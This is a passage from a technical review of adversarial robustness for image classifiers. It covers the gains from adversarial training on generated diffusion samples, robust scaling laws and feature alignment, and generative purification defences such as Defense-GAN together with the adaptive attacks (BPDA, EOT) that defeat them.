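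Generated samples also help when training uses random noise instead of attacks. Sehwag and colleagues tested them with randomised smoothing, in which a classifier trains on images with heavy random noise and later labels an input by a majority vote over thousands of noisy copies. The size of the majority gives a guarantee, correct with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the vote. For changes of up to 110/255 in ℓ2 norm, 10 million generated images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for 500,000 extra real photographs. The successful methods all train on the space around each sample as well as on the sample itself.

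The coverage condition has weaker support. Gowal and colleagues generated a million very blurry pictures by fitting a normal distribution to each class. Mixed with 80% real images, these pictures raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%, but mixtures with less than 50% real images lowered it. Gowal and colleagues take the gain as a sign that even nearly random samples can cover the realistic inputs. But their procedure describes each picture with 200 numbers, so all its samples lie in thin slices of the 3,072-dimensional image space. Strictly, the fitted distributions give almost every real photograph a probability of zero. The gain is also only about twice the spread between training runs, and it comes from the best of several mixtures.

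Another experiment supports the second proposition better. Gowal and colleagues treated the output of BigGAN, a large GAN, as real data and trained classifiers on 99% blurry pictures and 1% BigGAN pictures (about ten per batch). When that 1% included all ten classes, the largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest. High capacity evidently makes up for some of a generator's faults, provided that realistic samples appear at least occasionally.

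### Why some generators help more

Gowal and colleagues compared five generators on two measures. Complementarity is their nearest-neighbour check for copying. With an ideal generator, the training images, the test images and the other samples would each supply a third of the neighbours. Coverage is the share of test images that are the nearest test image to at least one sample. Even real training images cover only 52% of the test set in this way, because many of them share a neighbour. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder with many layers, and a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means more realistic samples. All other figures are in per cent:

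| Generator | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another sample | Coverage of test set | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry Gaussian fits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 12.2 | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 12.0 | 12.1 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 15.0 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 39.1 | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
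| DDPM | 29.3 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 3.15 | 60.73 |

Robust accuracy rises with coverage. At the bottom of the table, DDPM beats StyleGAN2 by more than two and a half points despite a worse FID. Gowal and colleagues suspect some memorisation by StyleGAN2, because the neighbours of its samples are slightly more often training images than test images.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference is 91 samples out of 10,000, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 75. Coverage of the test set differs by less than a percentage point. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison with features from another network, DDPM itself appeared more prone to copying, with 31.2% of its samples nearest to a training image and 26.4% nearest to a test image.

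Sehwag and colleagues have a better account. Their limit on how much average robustness can change between generated and real data is the last term of a larger bound:

robustness on real data ≥ robustness on its training samples − generalisation gap − distance between generated and real data.

The generalisation gap is how much performance drops between the training samples and fresh samples from the same generator. More samples can shrink this gap but not the last term, which depends only on how good the generator is. Mixing in real images reduces that term in proportion to their share of the data.

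Results from Gowal and colleagues show how large this loss can be. They trained one WRN-28-10 entirely on BigGAN samples and another entirely on DDPM samples. The BigGAN-trained network reached about 95% robust accuracy on fresh BigGAN samples but only 43% on real test images. For the DDPM-trained network, the figures were 64% and 58%. BigGAN samples are easy to classify robustly, probably because they vary so little, but much of what the network learns from them doesn't help it classify real images.

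The distance between generated and real images is very hard to calculate, so Sehwag and colleagues estimate it with a second classifier, the discriminator, which tries to tell the two apart. An ordinary discriminator is useless for this. A ResNet-18 spotted the fakes with at least 98% accuracy for all seven generators they tried. They therefore let an attacker alter every image by up to ε and trained the discriminator adversarially. As ε grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the generator is good. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line:

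ARC = ∫ (robust accuracy of the discriminator at ε − ½) dε.

They prove that the distance between the two distributions is at least four times ARC.

ARC was tested by adversarially training a separate ResNet-18 on a million samples from each of seven generators, with no real images, and then attacking it on real test images. ARC ranked the generators in exactly the order of their robust accuracy, which a random ranking would do once in 5,040 tries. FID's ranking was off by 1.7 places on average. It put StyleGAN above DDPM, although training on StyleGAN's samples gave 45.0% robust accuracy and training on DDPM's gave 53.1%. The generator with the worst FID came third in robust accuracy.

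This suggests why DDPM is better than its FID implies. Its samples differ from photographs, but the differences disappear under tiny changes to the pixels, and adversarial training already teaches a classifier to ignore such details. StyleGAN's faults remain after larger changes, so a robust classifier can come to rely on them.

Choosing samples that the discriminator could not easily distinguish from photographs helped only a little. Training on the top 10 million of 15 million by this measure gave 0.1 to 0.3 points more robust accuracy at 8/255 than training on a random 10 million.

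Sehwag and colleagues found that adding StyleGAN samples to real ones slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 53.1% to 52.5%, whereas Gowal and colleagues gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2. Gowal and colleagues tuned α separately for each generator, which may explain the difference, because a proportion of generated samples that suits diffusion may well be too high for StyleGAN.

### Robust overfitting

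Adversarial training is prone to a problem called robust overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images but keeps rising on training images, while clean accuracy improves on both. The classifier is learning to resist attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The usual remedy is to stop training early.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that 500,000 extra real photographs eliminate robust overfitting. Generated samples from DDPM also prevented it, but those from BigGAN and VDVAE did not. This paper and the study by Gowal and colleagues grew out of a single preprint and share many results, so neither independently confirms the other.

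Repetition is part of the problem. In a typical run on real images alone, the classifier sees each of the 50,000 images 400 times. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a million generated images, they trained for twice as long, but real images made up 30% of each batch, so each real image appeared about 240 times and each generated one 28 times.

Augmentation should also reduce overfitting, yet several earlier studies had found that it did nothing for robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues made it work by combining it with weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ, they kept a running average θ′, updated at every step by

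θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ,

and used θ′ for testing. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging works best if the classifiers along the way are all good. With ordinary augmentation, robust overfitting spoils the later ones, so the average gets worse too. CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, keeps robust accuracy steady. On its own CutMix gave no improvement over early stopping, but with weight averaging it raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%.

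That is about half the gain from a million diffusion samples, and CutMix needs no generator. Using both gave 60.73%, the same as diffusion samples alone. If the two methods worked in separate ways, their gains should roughly add up to more than 9 points, instead of the 6.3 observed. The smaller network may lack the capacity to benefit from both, and on the larger WRN-70-16 the combination reached 64.20%, compared with 63.58% for diffusion samples and 60.07% for CutMix. Even there, the combined gain was 7.1 points, well below the 9.4 points that the separate gains add up to. Generated samples probably help in large part by preventing overfitting.

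### Why robust training can learn from unlabelled pictures

In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng study simple models trained on generated samples that an ordinary classifier has labeled. They show that a new classifier can learn more from these samples than the old one had learned if it is trained adversarially, but not if it is trained in the ordinary way.

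Suppose a number y depends on a list of inputs x through y = θ₀ᵀx + noise. We estimate θ₀ from real data, use the estimate to label unlimited new inputs, and fit a new model to those labeled inputs. In ordinary training, the new model just recovers the original estimate, with all its errors.

In adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, the best weights aren't θ₀. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the best weights are

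θ_ε = (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. If the inputs are independent, this multiplies the weight on an input of variance s by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, an input with a variance of 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps only 1%. An input that hardly varies says little about y, but an attacker can still change it, so a robust model should almost ignore it. Directions that lead off the data manifold are the extreme case, since realistic images barely vary along them.

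A learner needs to know how the inputs vary to find these weights, and it can estimate this from unlabelled inputs. The assumptions built into a generator can also help. Xing and colleagues give the example of input features that are almost uncorrelated when they are far apart in the list. An estimator that assumes this learns the covariance matrix Σ more accurately from the same data. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use such an assumption, but a generator can produce samples that reflect it.

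The final error can be divided into label error, which comes from the first model's mistakes, and generator error, which comes from unrealistic samples. Label error matters relatively less as attacks get stronger. A few samples from a poor generator can still help by reducing the random error of the fit, but too many pull the model towards the wrong distribution. This agrees with the result for the blurry pictures, which worked best when they made up a fifth of the data.

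Xing and colleagues tested the theory by training a network to tell aeroplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They added unlabelled images, half showing aeroplanes or cars and half from the other eight classes, to imitate a generator that is only partly realistic. Giving the added images less than full weight raised robust accuracy from 76.1% to 79.6% when there were 2,000 of them, and from 86.2% to 87.5% when there were 18,000.

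The theory covers linear and logistic models, and its main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled data, which isn't true when both come from the same 50,000 images. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing extends the analysis to two-layer networks, which are still much simpler than a WRN-70-16, and finds that they predict about as well as a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

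### Labels, overfitting or coverage?

Generated samples could improve robustness by passing on the ordinary classifier's knowledge, by preventing overfitting or by covering regions that the training set misses. Better labels can't be the main reason. When Gowal and colleagues replaced a stronger labeller with one that was 74% accurate, wrong labels became about six times as common, but the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 fell only from 60.73% to 58.15%, still 3.7 points above the baseline. A WRN-28-10 trained adversarially on real images alone already has 84% clean accuracy, so it could learn little about the correct labels from the weaker labeller.

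Judging by the results with CutMix, preventing overfitting could account for about half of the gain at 8/255. It could account for more at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where Rebuffi and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12% with CutMix and to 77.37% with diffusion samples. The ImageNet results also fit this explanation. ImageNet has over a million training images, so each one needs less repetition, and generated samples helped only a little. Their benefit also shrank with longer training, from 2.3 points after 100 passes to 0.9 after 200, which suggests that some of it came from faster learning.

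Coverage is the most natural explanation for the rest, but the evidence for it is indirect. A WRN-28-10 trained on a million diffusion samples and no real images reached 58.43%, more than CutMix achieved with the real ones, so the samples must contain useful variety. But that variety may lie in regions the training images already surround rather than in the gaps that worried Zhang and colleagues. If the samples fill those gaps, robust accuracy should improve most on the test images furthest from the training set. Gowal and colleagues report only averages over all test images, so their results don't show whether it does.

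## How far do more and better generated samples raise robustness?

In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained with generated images had 66.10% robust accuracy at 8/255. Diffusion models have since improved a great deal, and researchers have trained classifiers for longer and on more samples. By 2024 the record had risen to 73.71%, and it does not seem to have risen since.

### Where the record stands

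In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network using 300 million generated images. In spring 2026 it still held the RobustBench record for "best known" robust accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy any attack has produced for a given network.

A modified copy of the same network has the leaderboard's highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%. After training, its designers added MeanSparse, an operation that flattens small variations in the network's internal features. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score, so MeanSparse had mostly made the standard attack less effective.

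The tables that Croce and colleagues published with their software in 2026 list these leaders, with accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The three CIFAR leaders all used diffusion samples. The ImageNet leader is a large network from a study of pre-training on partly masked images.

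### Better samples, then more of them

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, set the CIFAR-100 and ℓ2 records. They kept most of the 2021 recipe but took their samples from EDM, a newer diffusion model, instead of DDPM. EDM also generates images of a requested class, so each sample arrives with a label and no classifier has to guess one. A "pass" in the table means 50,000 training images, real and generated together, however many samples are available:

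| Network | Generated images | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million, EDM | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
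| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

On the smaller network, one million EDM samples raised robust accuracy as much as 100 million DDPM samples did, with a fifth of the training. Part of EDM's advantage came from the labels. When Wang and colleagues used EDM to generate images without specifying a class and then labeled them with a classifier, robust accuracy was 62.45%.

Wang and colleagues also selected their million samples, generating five million and keeping the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This is roughly the opposite of targeting the decision boundary, yet the gain was still large. They didn't report results for an unselected million.

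To measure the effect of quantity alone, they trained the WRN-28-10 for 400 passes with different numbers of generated samples. Without any, robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% but fell to 45.3% by the end, a severe case of robust overfitting. With 100,000 samples, it peaked at 58.9% and ended at 53.4%. With 500,000, the decline disappeared and robust accuracy was 62.8%. Increasing the number a hundredfold, to 50 million, added less than two percentage points.

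Wang and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the network's limited capacity, but the network also never saw most of the 50 million generated images, which must contribute too. Each pass included 35,000 generated images, so the network saw at most 14 million of them in 400 passes.

Results from longer training support this reading. With 20 million samples, going from 400 to 800 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 65.6%, and 2,400 passes gave 67.3%. With one million samples, doubling the passes (and the batch size) added only 0.6 points. Without generated images, longer training made the best result slightly worse. Robust overfitting was already gone at 500,000 samples, so preventing it can't explain these later gains. The extra variety must itself help, although nobody has shown that this variety lies in the gaps between training images.

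CutMix also gave about half the benefit of diffusion samples in the 2021 experiments, but with a million EDM samples it lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%.

Improving sample quality helps most when the samples are poor. A diffusion model that removes noise in only five steps produces visibly bad images, with an FID of 35.5, and training on them gave 57.8% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered FID to 2.5 and raised robust accuracy to 62.8%. Twenty steps, with an FID of 1.8, added another half a point, and more steps didn't help.

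Generated samples can also improve when the generator is trained on more real photographs. On TinyImageNet, a million samples from an EDM trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Samples from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Most of that larger gain probably comes from the additional photographs. The CIFAR-10 records don't have this advantage because their generators were trained only on CIFAR-10.

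### A scaling law for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a network's loss falls as the network and its training set grow. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images at a time. The images came from seven set-ups with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.5. The networks almost never saw an image twice, so the formula measures the value of fresh samples. Its main form is

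L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and L a loss that combines clean and robust performance. A, α and β are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images, and both are larger when FID is worse. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of that quality.

A training run takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. For language models, the usual estimate is 6 · N · D, where D counts pieces of words. Much of the difference arises because these image networks apply each weight at many positions in a picture, and because attacking every image makes a training step take about nine times as many operations as an ordinary one.

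A given amount of computation can train a larger network on fewer images or a smaller one on more, and the best balance depends on image quality. If the images are good, a tenfold increase in computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, it should go into a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because adding more bad samples helps little.

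By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues cut the network from 267 million parameters to 79 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%. The record of 73.71% came from a larger run on 500 million training images, including repeats, of which about one in eight was real.

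The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect samples (an FID of zero). Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end data-centre GPUs, whereas the record run used a little over 10^21 operations.

The compute estimate extrapolates the formula across nine orders of magnitude, and the plateau depends partly on which form of the formula is used. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three forms to the data. In the form used above, the loss for one good generator can't fall below 0.56. The simplest form has no such floor, and its predicted loss for the same generator is 0.50 at 10^25 operations. Both fit the existing runs reasonably well, so those runs alone can't establish that a plateau exists. The steep rise in compute is much better supported, since progress is slow under all three forms.

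### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by showing attacked images to people. Their best network fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including about 630 that it gets wrong without any attack. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, did the same.

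They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In some, the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. One attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the raters.

Attacks with a budget of 8/255 can change the true label of some CIFAR-10 images. The benchmark still scores these images by their original labels, so a classifier would have to disagree with human observers to get a perfect score.

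If the raters could also label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the plateau in the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures. I give it less weight. The raters were three colleagues, which is a very small sample. They also mislabeled more than one in ten of the same images before the attack, so a few points of the shortfall reflect small, difficult photographs. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90% doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them.

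The invalid images also explain only a modest part of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 failures, 72% of the total, the raters could still recognize the right object. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, but this was still about 17 points below the estimate for people, which rose to 96.46%.

Removing the same 727 images for every classifier would not be a lasting solution, because the attack made them invalid while trying to fool this network. It may fool a weaker network with changes that no person would notice. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people, so the problem should grow as classifiers improve. They propose restricting attacks to images that still match their labels.

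Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. The classifier then learns, for example, to label a picture as a horse when it no longer shows one.

### Using the diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model computes many internal features of a picture on the way to removing its noise. Training on its samples uses only the finished pictures. Huang and colleagues wanted to use the features as well, with a method they call diffusion representation alignment. In each training step:

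1. PGD attacks a training image, and the classifier computes features of the attacked version.
2. A frozen diffusion model receives the unattacked image with a little random noise added, and computes its own features.
3. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format.
4. Training rewards the classifier when the two sets of features point in similar directions.

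The total loss is the adversarial training loss minus 1.2 times the cosine similarity of the two sets. The classifier therefore learns to represent an attacked image of a frog much as the diffusion model represents the original. The diffusion model and the translating network are needed only during training, so the classifier runs as fast as before, unlike with purification.

Huang and colleagues tested it with and without generated images. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares and relates them to one another, and ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network. The ImageNet classifiers started from networks pre-trained on other images, and the budget there was 4/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, and all accuracies are in per cent:

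| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean | Clean with alignment | Robust | Robust with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62 | 89.18 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 92.32 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 93.17 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 50 million | 94.35 | 95.13 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 1 million | 68.53 | 69.95 | 36.52 | 37.43 |
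| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.91 | 74.53 | 49.40 | 51.77 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40 | 76.30 | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | none | 73.75 | 76.23 | 51.62 | 52.95 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 4 million | 74.67 | 76.86 | 54.88 | 55.53 |

Alignment improved both kinds of accuracy in every row, which is unusual because methods that raise one often lower the other. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.4 points of robustness without generated samples but about 0.6 with 20 million, so the features and the samples provide partly the same benefit there. The benefits overlapped much less on ImageNet, where samples alone added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B, alignment alone added 2.4, and the two together added 7.0.

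The ImageNet rows also show larger gains than in 2021, when Gowal and colleagues gained less than a point on that dataset from 5 million generated samples. Four million newer samples added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B. Better samples are a natural explanation, but the classifiers and their pre-training also differ.

To see how the two contributions differ, Huang and colleagues examined the features of four WRN-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked the directions in which the features vary and kept only the top few. Then they counted how many the network needed for 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many gave the highest robust accuracy:

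| Training | Directions for clean accuracy | Directions for best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With both | 15 | 23 |

Training on generated images concentrated the network's class information in fewer directions. Alignment spread it over more directions, and more of them remained useful under attack. Robust accuracy peaked at a certain number of directions and fell as more were added, presumably because attacks exploit the less important ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images concentrate this information because they are easier to classify than real ones, and doubt that image quality is the main reason the samples help. These measurements cover four networks on one dataset, so they show a difference but don't establish its cause.

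A control experiment indicates that learning to generate is important. Huang and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Aligning a classifier with this network's features gave 62.62%, worse than no alignment.

However, diffusion features are not a substitute for adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model, without attacking any images. This takes very little compute, and one version scored 46% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. But the same version scored only 33% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks. The classifier adds random noise to each input, which makes such results unreliable. When Huang and colleagues averaged over the noise during the attack, its accuracy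 fell to 17.3%.

### Quantity and quality beyond small pixel changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They distorted ImageNet pictures with geometric masks, added objects, noise, blur and changes of artistic style, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. On average, the failure rate was

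55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

This gives a failure rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest, which is 18,000 times as large. That drop of roughly 13 points is about the same as the drop from making the network ten times as large. It may still overstate the effect of the data, because the networks trained on more data also tended to be bigger.

How the training images were chosen seemed to matter more than how many there were. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the distorted images after training on a carefully curated collection. Two SigLIP networks nearly matched it but used about 155 times as much data. Many CLIP networks, trained on material gathered from the web, did worse than expected for the size of their training sets. DINOv2 also differs from the others in its training method, so its robustness can't be attributed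 to curation alone.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three networks on pictures with geometric masks. This helped against masks of other shapes, but not against masks in other colours. They did not test generated samples, and none of their distortions used a classifier's gradients. Their results make it less likely that adding more samples is enough, but they are weak evidence about robust accuracy at 8/255.

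Resistance to attacks and resistance to natural corruptions such as blur, noise and fog have not always improved together. Adversarial training usually helps with corruptions on average, but not with all of them. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of images under the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained classifiers correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%.

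The leading models for corruption robustness on RobustBench relied entirely on rule-based augmentation, which alters training images with fixed operations such as blending, shifting and recolouring. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding generated images would help. It used the million EDM images from Wang and colleagues, with some of them repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings. This style transfer mostly keeps the shapes in a picture but replaces its colours and textures.

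This gave 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the standard test set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, when combined with rule-based augmentation. The best entry in the tables from Croce and colleagues has 92.78%. The improvement is small, but the earlier records were set without generated images.

Siedel and colleagues also found that FID can be a poor guide to how useful generated images are for training. On CIFAR-100, the best results came from repainting 40% to 50% of the generated images, although this raised FID from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1. They suggest that generated images have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, and that random textures stop the classifier from relying on those flaws. The result suggests that a sample can look less like a photograph and still be better for training. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' finding that lower FID helps in adversarial training,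 because they varied the quality of one generator's output and tested a different kind of robustness.

### The cost of another point

The cost formula from Bartoldson and colleagues makes it possible to compare CIFAR-10 training runs. These figures leave out the cost of generating the images:

| Training run | Operations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 400 passes | 6 × 10^18 | 63.8% |
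| WRN-28-10, 2,400 passes | 3 × 10^19 | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16, 2,000 passes | 2 × 10^20 | 70.7% |
| 79-million-parameter network, same computation | 2 × 10^20 | 71.6% |
| Record network | over 10^21 | 73.7% |
| Predicted, with perfect samples | 10^30 | about 90% |

Robustness rose by about five points per tenfold increase in computation between the first run and the 79-million-parameter network, and by about three from there to the record. On the way to 90%, each tenfold increase would add fewer than two. Alignment looks more efficient. It lengthened CIFAR-10 training by about 4% and raised the robustness of the WRN-28-10 with 20 million samples by 0.55 points, a gain that would otherwise have taken perhaps a quarter more computation.

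The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed only slightly, from 22.6 points for the best network of 2021 to 20.0 for the current record. Better samples have mostly raised both accuracies together. On CIFAR-100, the best network still loses more than 32 points under attack.

Selecting generated images carefully could reduce the computation that training needs. Ghosh and colleagues got most of the benefit of a million generated images from a well-chosen fifth of them. Two newer methods instead save computation by attacking only some of the images in each training batch and using the rest unaltered, but they don't reduce the number of samples needed.

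In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of each training batch, favouring images with a small margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class). On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 40.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 38.0% when they attacked every image and 30.2% when they chose the quarter at random. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256.

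The baseline of 38.0% in this comparison is low, since other teams have reached about 50% with a ResNet-18 and no generated images, even under the much stronger AutoAttack. The attack used here may also have missed errors in all the classifiers, because the one with no adversarial training kept 11.6% accuracy, and a strong attack at this budget normally leaves such a network with almost none. Selection clearly beat random choice in this experiment, but it's less certain that selection matches well-tuned full training.

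Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that the margin describes the classifier only at the image itself. They prove that a classifier can be very confident about an image while its scores change arbitrarily fast nearby. Their method therefore makes an altered copy of each image, by shifting it or erasing a part, for example, and computes

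‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where f gives the classifier's scores, x is the image and x′ the copy. It then attacks the 20% to 30% of images with the highest values. Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy equal to or better than that of full adversarial training on four image datasets, with less training time.

The ratio cannot exceed the classifier's greatest sensitivity in the region that contains both pictures, so a high value is evidence of instability. But shifting a picture by a few pixels changes many colour values by far more than 8/255, so the score measures stability over much longer distances than an attacker can use. A low score therefore doesn't show that an image is safe from a small, well-aimed change.

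## What happens when the generative model cleans inputs at test time instead?

Purification changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is. Ordinary attacks push an image almost straight off the data manifold, so moving it back should undo most of the damage. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this works, but they assume the purifier always finds the closest image the generator can produce. Real purifiers only approximate that step, and they can't remove errors that lie within the generator's range.

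### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built the most direct version. They train a GAN on unaltered images, so that its generator G turns a short code z into a realistic picture. For each input x, the defence then takes four steps:

1. Pick ten random codes.
2. Adjust each code with 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated picture and the input.
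3. Keep the code z* that gives the closest picture.
4. Classify G(z*) and discard x.

The defence works with any classifier and assumes nothing about the attack. On MNIST, four classifiers using it kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy under white-box attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack left the same classifiers with 3% to 14% accuracy when they had no defence.

Searching for too long can lower accuracy under attack. In a test with black-box FGSM, this accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600, although accuracy on clean digits kept improving. A long search starts to reproduce the attacker's changes along with the digit.

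Samangouei and colleagues expected white-box attacks to be difficult because the gradient has to pass back through every step of the search, which they argued becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But making the gradient hard to compute doesn't remove any errors, and an attacker may not need it.

### Two ways around a missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues developed a technique for this situation, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f the classifier. Suppose that g rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 then changes nothing, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the purifier's output is close to its input, so the attacker can run the real purifier forwards and pretend, when computing the gradient, that it did nothing:

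∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The approximate gradient makes each step slightly wrong, but the attack usually still makes progress over many steps. If the approximation is too crude, the attacker can train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network's gradient instead.

The attack must still run the real purifier in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a purifier that moves each input to a nearby, more probable image. With BPDA, which uses the stand-in only in the backward pass, they cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%.

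Random purifiers cause a different problem, because the gradient changes every time the defence runs. A change that defeats one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k draws t₁ to t_k:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

The attack then follows a direction that works for typical draws. This takes k times as much computation, but the defence's randomness hinders the attack much less.

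### Defense-GAN under adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues first attacked an idealised Defense-GAN. They searched the generator's input codes z for one whose picture G(z) looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier would leave such a picture unchanged, because it lies in the generator's range. The search succeeded every time, and the average change to the digit was less than one and a half times the change needed to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN would therefore have given little protection even if it had purified inputs perfectly.

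The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its imperfect search replaced them with different ones. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, went much further. They began with a general attack that looks for two codes, z and z′, whose pictures are close together but get very different answers:

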